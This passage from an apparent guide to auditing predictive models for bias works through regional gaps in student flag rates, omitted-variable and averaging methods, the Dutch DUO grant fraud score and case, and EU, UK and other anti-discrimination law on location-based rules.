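(0.40 − 0.25) × 0.625 + (0.60 − 0.75) × 0.10 = 0.07875

or 7.875 percentage points. The remaining 8.375 of the 16.25 points are unexplained.

The unexplained part arises because the model flags students in the same category at different rates in the two regions. Averaged over the regions, 32.5% of students missed many assignments, and their flag rates differ by 5 points between regions. The other 67.5% missed few, and their flag rates differ by 10 points. The unexplained difference is therefore 0.325 × 5 + 0.675 × 10 = 8.375 points. About four-fifths of this comes from students who missed few assignments, so the assessor should first find out why the model flags 15% of them in one region and 5% in the other.

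With only 200 outlying students, the estimate is rough. The 95% interval for the unexplained part runs from about 2 to 14 points.

The size of the explained part depends on the choice of the simple average. It would be 8.25 points using the capital's flag rates and 7.5 using the outlying region's. Žliobaitė and colleagues chose the average because they assume that bias raises one group's rate about as much as it lowers the other's. They reject the overall rate in each category because, in their example, it would transfer the bias from gender to the programme. A programme with many female applicants would have a lower overall acceptance rate because of the bias against women.

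### When an explained difference is still an effect of location

Missed assignments explain the 7.875 points only arithmetically. If outages caused the extra missed assignments, those points are an effect of location.

If the assessor excludes assignments missed because of storms, the 30 outlying students who missed assignments only for that reason drop out of the count. The number of outlying students with many missed assignments then falls from 80 to 50, or 25%. Assuming nobody in the capital had an outage, the share there is still 25%, so the explained difference is zero and all 16.25 points are unexplained, although the model has flagged the same students.

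Žliobaitė and colleagues rule this case out by assumption. They require the law or a domain expert to choose the explanatory variable, and they assume that any past discrimination acted directly rather than through a variable such as location. Their results on a census dataset show why the choice matters, because relationship status explained much of the income gap between men and women but largely duplicates gender.

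The unexplained part can also mislead. Among students with few missed assignments, those from outlying areas might have lower quiz scores, which could justify flagging more of them. Splitting students by quiz score as well could shrink the unexplained part, but some groups would be very small.

Zhang, Wu and Wu, in *Causal Modeling-Based Discrimination Discovery and Removal*, object that earlier methods can't separate the influence of discrimination from everything else that correlates with it. They draw a graph of causes and estimate the effect along particular paths. For example, region might lead to missed work, and then to a flag, through either outages or paid farm work. The university could then decide which paths are acceptable. *Avoiding Discrimination through Causal Reasoning* (2017) notes that this is tedious in practice. The method is also only as reliable as the graph, which the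 assessor has to justify from knowledge of the courses and region. A university may only need to record why students miss work and repeat the split with those reasons separated.

### How leaving out region changes other weights

Removing region from a model can change how it uses the features that remain. Suppose a student's grade depends on weekly log-ins L and region R, where R is 1 for outlying students and 0 for capital students:

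grade = 60 + 2L − 6R

Among students from the same region, each additional log-in is associated with 2 more marks. Students from outlying regions score 6 marks lower than students from the capital with the same number of log-ins.

Log-ins also help to predict region. Suppose the best prediction of R is 0.8 − 0.05L, so that 60% of students with four log-ins are outlying, compared with 20% of students with twelve. If the university leaves R out, the regression in effect replaces it with this prediction:

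grade = 60 + 2L − 6(0.8 − 0.05L) = 55.2 + 2.3L

The log-in slope has risen from 2 to 2.3. In general, the change in slope equals the omitted variable's effect multiplied by its slope when regressed on the remaining feature, here −6 × −0.05 = 0.3. Statisticians call this omitted-variable bias. Grabowicz, Perello and Mishra (2022), in *Marrying Fairness and Explainability in Supervised Learning*, use the term "induced discrimination" for a change in the influence of features associated with a protected attribute.

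For a student with four log-ins, the new model predicts a mark of 64.4. The original equation predicts 68 for a student in the capital and 62 for one in an outlying area, and 64.4 is the average of these for a group in which 60% live in outlying areas. The new model therefore predicts 3.6 marks less for a student in the capital with four log-ins, because most students with so few log-ins live outside the capital.

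If region had no effect on grades once log-ins were known, the slope on log-ins would stay at 2 when region was left out of the model, even though the two are correlated. *A Discussion of Discrimination and Fairness in Insurance Pricing* (2022) gives an example of this kind, where the protected attribute adds no predictive information beyond the other inputs, so leaving it out creates no proxy effect.

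An assessor can test for the bias by fitting the model with and without region. If another variable's coefficient shifts, *Fairness Testing for Algorithmic Pricing* (2026) treats the shift as direct evidence that the other variable acts as a proxy. Here, adding region lowers the log-in slope from 2.3 to 2. The test is harder to apply to a random forest, which has no single slope to compare.

### Holding region at its average

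Pope and Sydnor (2011), in *Implementing Anti-discrimination Policies in Statistical Profiling Models*, propose a remedy that uses the protected variable in training but gives it no influence on differences between predictions. The university fits the model with region included, then makes every prediction with region held at its average. One student in five is outlying, so R is set to 0.2 for everyone:

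grade = 60 + 2L − 6 × 0.2 = 58.8 + 2L

This gives the same result as predicting each student's grade once as a capital student and once as an outlying student, then averaging the two with weights of 80% and 20%.

| Log-ins | Capital, region included | Outlying, region included | Region left out | Region averaged out |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 4 | 68 | 62 | 64.4 | 66.8 |
| 12 | 84 | 78 | 82.8 | 82.8 |
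| 16 | 92 | 86 | 92.0 | 90.8 |

Averaging the predictions over region returns the log-in slope to 2. This raises the prediction for a student with four log-ins from 64.4 to 66.8 and slightly lowers the prediction for a student with sixteen.

Averaging out region narrows the gap between regions' predicted marks but doesn't close it. If students in the capital average 12.5 log-ins and students in outlying regions average 10, the gap in average predictions is 11 marks with region included in the model, 5.75 with region left out and 5 with region averaged out. The remaining 5 marks come from the difference in log-ins. If poor connections caused that difference, those 5 marks are still an effect of location.

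Pope and Sydnor applied the method to data from a US programme for unemployed workers and report that it eliminates proxy effects while predicting more accurately than a model without the contentious variables. Insurance researchers use the same averaging to calculate what they call discrimination-free prices, and *A multi-task network approach for calculating discrimination-free insurance prices* (2022) notes that the weights don't have to match the population. A university could choose different weights to keep its overall average prediction correct.

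Tenev (2024), in *De-Biasing Models of Biased Decisions*, tested averaging on about two million US mortgage applications. Lenders had denied 9.5% of Hispanic or Latino applicants. Tenev changed approvals to denials at random until that rate doubled, then trained a machine-learning model on the altered decisions. Without ethnicity as an input, the model denied 17.3% of these applicants, so it reproduced most of the added bias. Averaging over ethnicity reduced the rate to 13.5%. Tenev set the threshold to match the higher overall denial rate in the altered data, so the original 9.5% was not quite the right target.

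In a second experiment, which is closer to regional bias in grades, Tenev changed approvals to denials in the neighbourhoods with the highest proportions of Hispanic or Latino residents. Leaving out ethnicity again failed to remove the bias, while averaging over both ethnicity and county worked much better. The improvement depended on knowing that the bias might act through location. Averaging over county also removed whatever it could legitimately add to the predictions.

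### Interactions and unmeasured causes

Averaging works in the log-in example because each log-in corresponds to 2 marks in both regions. But suppose that grades follow 60 + 2L in the capital and 70 + 0.5L in the outlying region, where L is the number of log-ins and students download files to study offline. An outlying student with four log-ins should get 72, but the averaged prediction is 68.8. With twelve log-ins, the student should get 76, but the prediction is 82.4, so an advisor may miss a student who needs help.

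Tenev warns that when a group is very small, the averaged prediction approaches the prediction for the majority. With interactions like these, the predictions may also be too high or too low overall and need rescaling. The assessor should therefore recheck the errors in each region after averaging.

Unmeasured causes are harder to deal with. Suppose two students in the capital study equally hard, but one has a poor connection and logs in four times a week while the other logs in nine times. The model predicts grades 10 marks apart. Averaging out region leaves this difference unchanged, because both students live in the same region. To correct for it, the university would have to measure connection quality and include it when fitting the model.

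The 6-mark regional effect is a mixture, and the regression estimates only its total. It might include marks lost to dropped calls, which averaging would rightly remove to the extent that every outlying student loses the same number. It might also include the effect of weaker mathematics teaching in the region's schools, which leaves some students needing help.

### The decision matters as well as accuracy

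Suppose a student on a storm-prone island has a 60% predicted risk of failing, mainly because of missed deadlines. The prediction may be accurate if the course keeps its fixed online deadlines. It would be a good reason to offer her printed notes, a mobile data allowance or an extension, but not to put her in a slower mathematics class, because missing deadlines during power cuts isn't evidence that she is weak at mathematics.

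Poor connectivity can justify offering a student help, but not lowering the estimate of their ability. An accurate model predicts the recorded outcome, but the university still has to decide whether that outcome is the right basis for the decision and whether it is fair to hold the cause of the prediction against the student.

Baker and colleagues consider a master's programme that admits only applicants who are likely to succeed. They argue that if economic or historical disadvantages make one group less likely to succeed, a model that uses group membership will systematically exclude members of that group, even if its predictions are accurate. They see less risk in telling students their own chances, because the students then decide what to do.

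The reason a student is flagged also affects what help is useful. Baker and colleagues describe two students with similar disadvantages, one of whom misses school to care for someone at home while the other disengages in class. An advisor could work out which kind of help to offer if the dashboard showed "missed three deadlines during an outage", but not if it showed only "outlying region".

A serious argument against removing regional information is that, if region is a true sign of risk, students may lose help they need. Suppose advisors contact everyone with a predicted grade below 65. Among students with four log-ins, a model that includes region predicts 62 for outlying students and 68 for capital students, so it flags only the outlying students. Leaving region out gives both groups 64.4, so the model flags them all. Averaging out region gives both 66.8, so it flags none of them, even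 though the outlying students are on course to average 62.

*On the Fairness of Machine-Assisted Human Decisions* (2021), a theoretical paper, similarly argues that when human decision-makers hold biased beliefs, excluding close proxies may increase disparities if it makes predictions less informative about true differences between groups. For example, an advisor who gets a vague prediction may rely more on assumptions about people from the provinces. The paper presents the argument as an extension of its model rather than a tested result.

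Tenev's experiment shows that removing signal can make a model less accurate. One method penalised the model for any association between denials and ethnicity. It had the smallest gap in denial rates but was the least accurate, with an AUC of 0.70 measured against the original decisions, compared with 0.79 for averaging. It also identified the fewest of the applicants whom lenders had denied.

The argument for keeping the regional signal is strongest when the prediction triggers an offer of help and the label is sound. It is much weaker for scholarships and penalties, where keeping the signal counts a region's disadvantages against its students. Even for offers of help, a university that averages out region could lower the threshold for help, or provide connectivity support to anyone who reports a problem. Whether to use region as an input is a separate choice.

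### Wording the findings

An assessor's report should state what the test measured and which explanations remain possible. Readers can mistake "the gap is explained" for a justification and "the gap is unexplained" for proof of discrimination. An explained gap can still reflect bias. Tenev's model without ethnicity, for example, reproduced bias that Tenev had deliberately added, even though factors other than ethnicity fully explained its predictions.

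The table gives example wording based on the hypothetical results.

| Result | What the assessor may write |
|---|---|
| A feature predicts failure within both regions | "In both regions, students who missed many early assignments failed more often than those who missed few. We have not shown that the missed work caused them to fail." |
| Missed deadlines coincide with outages | "Among outlying students, deadlines missed during outages were a weaker sign of failure than other missed deadlines. This comparison includes only 30 students affected by outages." |
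| The label may be biased | "We measured accuracy against recorded grades. Dropped calls may have lowered some of them, so our figures may not show how well the model identifies students who have not learned the material." |
| Part of the gap is explained | "Differences in early missed assignments account for 7.9 of the 16.25 points. Outages may have caused some of those differences, so we do not treat this part of the gap as justified." |
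| Part of the gap is unexplained | "After we adjusted for early missed assignments, a gap of about 8 points remained, with a 95% interval of 2 to 14. Factors we did not measure may account for some or all of it." |
| A slope changes when region is added | "Adding region reduced the log-in slope from 2.3 to 2.0 marks. The model without region therefore uses log-ins partly as a proxy for region." |
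| No slope changes noticeably | "Adding region made little difference to the slopes in this linear model. We did not test for interactions, and the features may still reflect differences in connection quality." |
| Region is averaged out | "Averaging out region raised the predicted grade at four log-ins from 64.4 to 66.8. It did not correct for outages that reduced students' log-ins, and it may hide some students who need help." |

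## How distance from parents became a proxy in the Dutch student-grant checks

From 2012 to 2023, DUO, the Dutch agency that pays student grants, scored students on how likely they were to be claiming grant money fraudulently. The scoring system was not a learning-analytics model, because it used fixed rules written by people and did not predict grades or dropout. It is relevant here because one of its inputs, the distance between a student's address and their parents', stood in for migration background.

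### The grant and the score

Dutch students get a larger grant if they live away from their parents. According to Amnesty International's *Profiled Without Protection*, vocational students in 2024 received €296.51 a month if they lived away from home and €90.85 if they didn't, while students in higher education received €274.90 or €110.30. A student who registered at a friend's address but still lived at home could therefore gain about €206 a month in vocational education or €165 in higher education.

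Holstege, Jorgensen and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm*, give the formula for the score:

risk score = education factor × (points for distance and age + adjustment)

The education factor was 1.2 for the two lowest levels of vocational education, 1.1 for the two higher levels, 1.0 for higher professional education and 0.8 for university. DUO measured the distance between the postcodes of the two registered addresses. The adjustment added as many as 30 points for some students aged 21 or over, depending on their registered ages and how long they had lived away.

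The table gives the scores of students aged 19 or 20, who got no adjustment.

| Distance from parents | Lowest vocational levels | Higher professional | University |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Same postcode | 132 | 110 | 88 |
| Up to 1 km | 114 | 95 | 76 |
| 1–2 km | 102 | 85 | 68 |
| 2–5 km | 90 | 75 | 60 |
| 5–10 km | 78 | 65 | 52 |
| 10–20 km | 48 | 40 | 32 |
| 20–50 km | 30 | 25 | 20 |
| Over 50 km | 24 | 20 | 16 |

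A score of 80 or more meant very high risk and 60–79 meant high risk. The other categories were medium, low, very low and unknown risk. Holstege and colleagues count the top two categories as "high risk".

Distance had more influence than either of the other inputs. Students with the same postcode as their parents counted as high risk whatever their age or type of education, because the lowest score they could get was 64. Students who lived more than 20 km from their parents could not reach 60, even with the adjustment.

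### Why distance tracked migration background

DUO assumed that students registered close to their parents were more likely to be living with them. This is a reasonable guess, because a student has less reason to pay rent two kilometres from the family home, and someone who needs a false address will probably ask a friend or relative nearby. But Amnesty reports that the designers relied on their experience and common sense, and that DUO never substantiated the profile.

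Short distances were also more common among some groups of honest students. In the 2014 data, students living within 10 km of their parents were more likely than others to have a non-European migration background, meaning that they or at least one parent was born outside Europe. The audit didn't establish why. One plausible reason is that many of these families live in large cities, where a student can move out and stay in the same city. Another is that some students move in with relatives. Two of the five former students Amnesty interviewed had lived with a grandmother or an uncle.

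Education type worked in the same direction, since vocational students had higher scores and were more likely to have a non-European background. Age partly worked in the opposite direction, since students over 22 were also more likely to have this background, but older students received fewer points. An assessor therefore has to check the direction and strength of each correlation.

### From score to home visit

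The Dutch education ministry's letter to parliament, *Brief van de Minister van Onderwijs, Cultuur en Wetenschap* (2024), describes how DUO staff went through the list after the scoring and chose which students to investigate. An outside firm visited them and reported back, and DUO then decided whether each student was entitled to the grant.

According to Amnesty, staff focused on the three highest risk categories. They looked for students who lived with a relative, had a long journey to college or shared a small home with many other people. They also looked for students registered close to their parents, so distance counted twice, in the score and in the manual selection. They passed over students who lived alone or in student housing.

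The visits were unannounced, and inspectors could ask to look inside cupboards. If nobody answered the door, they could question the neighbours. DUO only had to show that the student plausibly didn't live at the registered address. It could then reclaim the extra grant and add a fine of up to half that amount, or up to all of it for a repeat offence.

### Auditing the score without individual background data

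DUO didn't use data on students' origins in these checks, which helped the problem go unnoticed. DUO's internal investigation, *Intern onderzoek controle uitwonendenbeurs* (2024), describes an earlier government-wide search for risk models that misused nationality and similar data. DUO left the grant score out of that search because the score didn't use such data. DUO had also told the minister that it might have a blind spot and proposed an outside study, but it hadn't carried out the study when the scandal broke.

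In June 2023, journalists reported that 32 lawyers had represented 376 students in appeals against DUO, and that 367 of those students had a migration background. These figures were a good reason to investigate, but they couldn't show how the score affected students in general, because they covered only those who had been penalised and had hired one of these lawyers.

Holstege and colleagues tested a way to audit a score when nobody has data on individual students' backgrounds. Several of them work for Algorithm Audit, a Dutch organisation that DUO had hired for an earlier audit. Their program searches for groups of similar students with unusually high or low flag rates. They compared flag rates rather than errors because DUO had recorded the outcome of a manual review for only 3,179 students.

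The 2014 data covered 248,649 students. The researchers left out 34,050 whose risk was unknown, for example because DUO had no distance for them, and clustered the remaining 214,599. The program works as follows:

1. It puts all the students in one cluster.
2. It selects the cluster in which the high-risk label varies most, which is the one with a flag rate closest to 50%.
3. It splits that cluster in two, grouping students with similar education, age and distance.
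4. It keeps the split if both parts are large enough and at least one has a flag rate as high as the original cluster's.
5. It returns to step 2 until it has no more clusters to try.

The researchers used 80% of the students to find the clusters and the other 20% to test whether the clusters' flag rates differed. Using the same students for both would exaggerate the differences, because the program searches for clusters with different flag rates.

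| Main characteristics of the cluster | Students | High risk | Estimated non-European background |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| University students, mostly far from their parents | 56,354 | 3% | 10% |
| Mostly in higher professional education | 123,203 | 19% | 17% |
| More vocational students, living closer to their parents | 35,042 | 50% | 41% |

The last column shows each cluster's estimated share of students with a non-European background. The national statistics office linked students' records to data on their origins, but released only totals for each combination of education, age and distance. The researchers used these totals to calculate the estimates. For example, if a cluster contains 600 students with a combination for which the share is 50% and 400 with one for which it is 20%, the estimate for the cluster is 38%.

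The 2019 data gave a similar result with two clusters. In one, 46% of students had high-risk scores and an estimated 36% had a non-European background. In the other, the corresponding figures were 17% and 14%.

### What the clustering could and couldn't find

The clusters' different flag rates are to be expected, because the program grouped students by the same three characteristics that determined the score. A cluster with many vocational students living near their parents was bound to have a high flag rate. Statistical significance adds little with this many students. In the 2014 test data, even the gap of two percentage points between the middle cluster and everyone else was highly significant.

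More importantly, the cluster with the highest flag rate also had the largest share of students with a non-European background. Without the statistics office's totals, an auditor would have known only that the score disproportionately flagged vocational students who lived near their parents, and someone would still have had to ask about those students' backgrounds. The method could also miss a disadvantaged group whose members were spread evenly across the clusters.

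Cluster averages can understate a disparity too. If the score had flagged both groups at the same rate within each cluster, the table's figures would imply that it rated about 28% of students with a non-European background high risk, compared with 18% of everyone else, a ratio of about 1.5. A follow-up study by Algorithm Audit, which used the statistics office's data directly, found that the score rated students with a non-European background high risk twice as often as students of Dutch origin. The comparison groups differ slightly, but part of the disparity probably lay within the clusters.

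The analysis also leaves out students whose distance from their parents was unknown. DUO gave these students low priority for checks. If many of them had parents abroad, a larger share of this group may have had a migration background. In that case, leaving them out could make the disparity among all grant recipients look larger than it was.

### The score and the staff decisions

The follow-up study found a much larger disparity after staff had selected students for home visits. According to Ministerie van OCW, staff chose students with a non-European background six times as often as students of Dutch origin. If this ratio compares all students in each group, the manual selection roughly tripled the score's twofold disparity.

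Two other findings support the conclusion that the score wasn't the only cause. PwC, a consultancy hired by the ministry, thought DUO had probably checked applicants in neighbourhoods where many residents have a migration background more often than their risk profile would predict. Algorithm Audit's first study found the same for students who lived close to their parents.

The ministry says the research gave no indication of deliberate bias, and that the work instructions could have had this effect. For example, the rule against visiting student housing exempted students who lived there, whatever their scores. If students with a migration background were less likely to live in student housing, the rule would have left more of them on the list.

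The threefold increase also reflects more than staff judgement. Staff used distance again, and they saw the risk categories, which contain more information than a high-risk label. Students with a non-European background may have been especially common in the very-high category. To separate these effects, an assessor would need to compare selection rates for students with the same score, then repeat the comparison without the instructions on distance and housing. Removing distance only from the score would probably have left much of the disparity in home visits.

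### Findings, apology and compensation

The education minister concluded in March 2024 that the selection process had indirectly discriminated against some groups, including students with a migration background, and apologised on behalf of the government. In October, a court in Overijssel excluded the evidence from one student's check because indirect discrimination in the selection had made it unlawful. DUO had no other evidence, so the court annulled its decision.

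In November 2024, the minister decided to reverse every fine and repayment demand that had followed a risk-based check between 2012 and June 2023, which affected about 10,000 students. Of the €61 million cost, about €47 million was for the reversals and €14 million for administration. The minister accepted that some students who had deliberately misused the grant would get money back, because DUO had gathered the evidence against them in the same unlawful way.

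The Dutch Data Protection Authority also concluded that month that the algorithm was discriminatory. Amnesty agreed but criticised the authority for not examining whether DUO had an objective justification. Amnesty's own analysis found discrimination by race. It also found discrimination by socio-economic status, which the government had not acknowledged, because vocational students automatically received higher risk scores.

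In Ministerie van OCW's *Brief van de Minister van Onderwijs, Cultuur en Wetenschap* (2026), the minister accepts that the state is liable for damages. DUO will offer €2,000 plus interest to each of the roughly 10,000 students it penalised, who can choose an individual assessment instead. About 12,000 students who had a home visit but no penalty will be offered €500. The ministry expects this to cost another €80 million, about half of it for administration. DUO began the reversals in September 2025 and expects to finish them in 2028.

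### Checks since 2023

DUO stopped using the score in June 2023 and now selects students at random, excluding some vulnerable groups. *Stand van de Uitvoering* (Ministerie van OCW, June 2026) says that selected students now get a letter before a home visit. In a 2025 pilot, DUO asked randomly chosen students to send proof of where they lived, such as a rental contract, and many did. It plans to make this a regular step before any more intrusive check, starting in the 2026/27 academic year.

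DUO is also preparing a new risk-based selection model. In June 2026, it was still setting up a secure environment to analyse data from past checks. In a parliamentary motion, *Motie van het lid Ergin*, Ergin (2026) called for an outside test of the new approach for proportionality, bias and discrimination before its introduction. The ministry says this test will take place.

A state commission on discrimination and racism advised the government to stop data-driven profiling in public services, according to *‘Stop met DUO-achtige opsporing van fraude’* (2026), an article in the university newspaper Advalvas. The commission warned that filtering people by postcode, education or income can easily introduce unlawful distinctions.

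### What evidence could have justified the distance rule

DUO needed evidence that distance predicted misuse among the students it was checking. The best source would have been random checks, with results broken down by distance band and type of education. DUO ran random checks in 2014 and 2017, but the ministry admits that neither it nor DUO properly evaluated the selection process or corrected it.

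A later analysis of those checks found that age and education predicted too little to justify using them. Distance seemed to have some predictive value, but only in certain bands and only for students in higher professional education and at university. New students in these two groups couldn't get the grant between 2015 and 2023, so DUO eventually checked only vocational students. DUO considered changing the score after 2015 but decided not to. In the distance rule's last years, DUO applied it almost entirely to students for whom nobody had shown that it worked.

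The ministry's main argument for risk-based selection is that it found more misuse per check. DUO established misuse in 3.6% of the random checks in 2014 and 3.8% in 2017, compared with 38.9% and 35.3% of the risk-based checks in 2014 and 2019. A tenfold difference is good evidence that the whole process was better than chance at finding cases that DUO would penalise. But the process combined the score with staff research into each student's home, so it is impossible to tell from the difference how much distance contributed.

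The recorded outcomes were also unreliable. Mohammed Elazizi told Amnesty that he had moved in with his uncle to help care for his grandmother. He was out when inspectors came, and three neighbours said they had never seen "a student" there. A court upheld DUO's decision to reclaim his grant because he couldn't prove that he lived at the address, but cancelled his fine because DUO couldn't prove that he didn't. Outcomes that depend so heavily on who has the burden of proof are a poor test of a fraud score, and the label bias may be worse for students who live with relatives.

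Even a valid correlation would not have been enough to justify the rule, since European law also requires a measure to be necessary. DUO would have had to compare the rule with less harmful alternatives, such as asking for a rental contract first. It also needed to know how many innocent students in each group its visits affected, which would have required the data on origins that it obtained only in 2024.

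Collecting this evidence takes many checks. Suppose 6% of vocational students living near their parents misused the grant, compared with 3% of those living further away. For an 80% chance of detecting the difference, DUO would need to check about 750 randomly chosen students in each group. Misuse now appears to be much rarer. According to figures the ministry gave Amnesty, DUO withdrew the grant in only 0.54% of the cases it investigated between summer 2023 and autumn 2024, although it had also begun letting students submit more evidence. At that rate, 1,000 random checks would find about five cases.

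The ministry says a shortage of clean, reliable data still makes it hard to validate the new model. Records from the old risk-based checks are plentiful, but they mostly describe students already selected by the risk score and staff. A model trained on those records could learn to select the same kinds of students again.

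## When the law allows a model to affect regions differently

Whether a regional gap is unlawful depends on the country and on what the university does with the prediction. The assessor should first check whether the law protects region itself or only a related characteristic, such as ethnic or national origin.

### Is region a protected characteristic?

France is one of the few countries that prohibit discrimination based on place of residence. Its 2008 anti-discrimination act has listed residence as a protected ground since 2014 and covers education. A student from a poor suburb of Marseille could therefore complain about a model's use of postcodes without showing a link to ethnicity. The university could defend the difference in treatment if it had a legitimate aim and used necessary and appropriate means.

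Article 15 of India's constitution forbids the state to discriminate against citizens solely because of their religion, race, caste, sex or place of birth. In *D.P. Joshi v State of Madhya Bharat* (1955), the Supreme Court allowed a medical college to charge a fee only to students from outside the state, because residence is not the same as place of birth. Residence rules can still violate the general right to equality, and the court struck down residence quotas for postgraduate medical places on that ground in January 2025.

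The main EU, UK and US laws on race discrimination do not list region. The EU's Directive 2000/43 covers racial or ethnic origin, the UK's Equality Act also covers nationality and national origin, and Title VI of the US Civil Rights Act covers race, colour and national origin. Under these laws, the assessor has to find out how much of a regional gap affects a protected group.

Suppose 120 of the invented university's 200 outlying students belong to an ethnic minority, as do 80 of the 800 capital students. If the model flags minority students and others at the same rate within each region, then

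ethnic gap = regional gap × (share of minority students who are outlying − share of other students who are outlying)

The regional gap in flag rates is 16.25 percentage points, and 60% of minority students are outlying, compared with 10% of other students. Multiplying the regional gap by the difference between these shares gives an ethnic gap of about 8 points. If the shares were equal, the estimated ethnic gap would be zero, however large the regional gap. This is only a first estimate, because a model may also treat ethnic groups differently within a region.

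In the EU, a residence rule can also disadvantage citizens of other member states. Belgium capped the number of non-resident students in some medical and related courses. In *Bressol* (2010), the Court of Justice held that the cap was indirect discrimination by nationality unless Belgium could justify it by the need to protect public health.

### The EU test, as applied to electricity meters

Under Directive 2000/43, a practice that appears neutral but puts people of a racial or ethnic origin at a particular disadvantage is lawful only if it has a legitimate aim and uses appropriate and necessary means. The leading case on a rule based on location is the Court of Justice of the European Union's *CHEZ Razpredelenie Bulgaria AD v Komisia za zashtita ot diskriminatsia* (2015).

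In a mainly Roma district of the Bulgarian town of Dupnitsa, the electricity company CHEZ had put its meters on pylons, six to seven metres above the ground. In other districts, its meters were at 1.7 metres. Anelia Nikolova, who ran a grocer's shop in the district, suspected that CHEZ was overcharging her but couldn't read her meter to check.

**Neutral practice.** CHEZ said it had chosen districts with many cases of tampering and illegal connections. The Court accepted this criterion as "apparently neutral", meaning only that it looks neutral at first glance. A model that applies one threshold to every student would easily meet this condition.

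**Particular disadvantage.** CHEZ used the pylons only in mainly Roma districts, so the practice was liable to affect Roma people in considerably greater proportions than others. The Court set no minimum percentage and did not require the disadvantage to be especially serious. A claimant also does not have to prove an ethnic motive. Nikolova told the Court that she was not Roma, but she could still bring a claim because she suffered the same disadvantage as her Roma neighbours. On that reasoning, a student from the ethnic majority who lives in an outlying region could challenge a model that disadvantages the region's minority.

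Preventing fraud and protecting people from dangerous connections are legitimate aims. But CHEZ had to prove that tampering had occurred, how common it was, and why there was still a major risk of it so many years later. Its claim to the Bulgarian court that the problem was "common knowledge" was not enough. A university would similarly need evidence that its model predicts failure among the students it is scoring now.

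**Appropriate and necessary means.** Raising the meters probably deterred tampering, so the Court thought the practice appropriate, but it was much more doubtful that the practice was necessary. Bulgaria's anti-discrimination commission said other electricity companies had returned their meters to normal height and used other methods to prevent tampering. If those methods would work in these districts and restrict residents less, CHEZ had to use them.

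Even if there is no good alternative, the harm must not be disproportionate to the aim. The pylons stigmatised a whole district, although most residents had done nothing wrong, and made it very hard for people to check their bills. The Court indicated that CHEZ could not justify this, but left the final decision to the Bulgarian court.

### Choosing whom to compare

The Bulgarian court doubted the comparison between districts, because the pylons also affected non-Roma residents of Roma districts and did not affect Roma people who lived elsewhere. The Court of Justice did not see this as an obstacle. In principle, all of one company's customers in a town are in a comparable situation with respect to their meters, because they all need to measure their electricity use.

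Which students count as similar therefore depends on what the practice provides or takes away. This supports comparing recall across regions when a model is used for tutoring, and false-positive rates when it is used for admission, rather than flag rates among all students. This is an inference from *CHEZ*, and courts have not yet settled how that case applies to predictive models.

### When a location rule becomes direct discrimination

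A rule based on location is direct discrimination if an institution introduces or keeps it for reasons relating to the ethnic origin of most people who live in the area. The law provides no general defence of justification for direct discrimination, so the institution's reasons for choosing a feature can matter more than the feature's effect.

In *CHEZ*, the Court listed facts that could suggest such a reason:

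- The company used the pylons only in districts known to be mainly Roma.
- It had said in other cases that Roma people did most of the tampering.
- It gave no evidence of the tampering when the Bulgarian court asked for it.
- It applied the practice for years to every resident, whatever that person had done.

If facts like these create a presumption of discrimination, the burden of proof shifts to the institution. A university that refused to explain its model could weaken its case, because the national court must ensure that a refusal to disclose information doesn't defeat the directive's purpose.

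The Court returned to location rules in December 2025, in case C-417/23, about Danish public housing. Denmark requires plans to reduce the share of public family housing in "transformation areas". These areas have social problems such as high unemployment or crime, and for five years more than half of their residents have been "immigrants from non-Western countries and their descendants". Under these plans, some tenants have lost or will lose their leases.

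According to *Prohibition of discrimination* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union's press release on the judgment, the areas should be compared with others that have similar social problems but a smaller share of such residents. The law discriminates directly if its adoption was based on the ethnic origin of most residents and it treats them less favourably than people in those comparable areas. Otherwise, it may still discriminate indirectly. A Danish court would then have to assess whether the law pursues social cohesion consistently, given that it spares areas that differ only in their residents' origins.

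The Court also said that neither nationality nor country of birth is enough on its own to establish ethnic origin, which depends on several factors, including language, religion and culture. But a category that combines several ethnic origins can still have a direct link with ethnicity. Tamara Ćapeta, the advocate general who advised the Court, had gone further, concluding in the *Advocate General's Opinion in Case C-417/23* (2025) that the law was direct discrimination. Dagmar Schiek, a law professor at University College Dublin, told Courthouse News Service that the judgment had again avoided clearly defining ethnic origin.

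That uncertainty mattered when Denmark's Supreme Court decided a related dispute on 23 November 2026. A housing association in Helsingør had ended 91 leases to stop an estate from being classed as a "hard ghetto". The court's own summary, *Om forskelsbehandling på grund af etnicitet* (Højesteret, 2026), states that the "non-Western" criterion was neither direct nor indirect discrimination. A Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, *Danish court backs 'ghetto law' evictions, hard line stance on immigration*, says the judges considered the criterion neutral and found no evidence that particular ethnic groups were at a disadvantage. The tenants' lawyer, Eddie Khawaja, objected that the court had looked more at the law's wording than at its effects.

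The Danish decision is hard to reconcile with the spirit of the EU judgment, although the EU court left national judges to decide the facts. The practical lesson for an assessor is that a gap between "non-Western" students and everyone else may not persuade a court that any ethnic group is at a disadvantage. The assessor should also report results for more specific groups where those groups are large enough.

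The two cases also show how the severity of the harm affects the balance. The EU Agency for Fundamental Rights (FRA) record *CJEU Case C-417/23 / Judgment* (2025) quotes the Court calling the loss of one's home "a most extreme form of interference" with the right to respect for the home. Missing a tutoring offer is far less serious, and losing a university place is somewhere in between.

### The UK test and inherently discriminatory proxies

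Section 19 of the UK's Equality Act 2010 has much the same structure as the EU test. A practice that applies to everyone is indirectly discriminatory if it puts people who share a protected characteristic, including the claimant, at a particular disadvantage and the university cannot show that it is a proportionate means of achieving a legitimate aim. Since January 2024, section 19A has also let people outside the protected group claim if they suffer substantively the same disadvantage, as Nikolova did.

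A claimant doesn't have to explain why the practice disadvantages the group. In *Essop v Home Office* (2017), older and ethnic-minority civil servants had lower pass rates in a skills test required for promotion, and nobody knew why. The Supreme Court held that the difference in results could be enough to require a justification. A student challenging a complex model could therefore rely on evidence that it wrongly flags more minority students, without working out which features are responsible.

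Weerts and colleagues argue that using some proxies amounts to direct discrimination, even if the developer did not intend to discriminate. The proxy must be inextricably linked to a protected characteristic and must significantly influence the unfavourable result. The university would then generally not be able to justify the model in law, however accurate it was.

Courts disagree about how close the link must be. UK judges look for "exact correspondence", meaning that everyone the criterion disadvantages must have the protected characteristic. In *James v Eastleigh* (1990), a council gave free swimming to people who had reached the state pension age, then 60 for women and 65 for men. Only men aged 60 to 64 lost out by comparison, so the rule was direct sex discrimination. The EU court has taken a broader view, holding that a workplace ban on large religious, political or philosophical signs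 could be direct discrimination, although some people wear such signs for political reasons.

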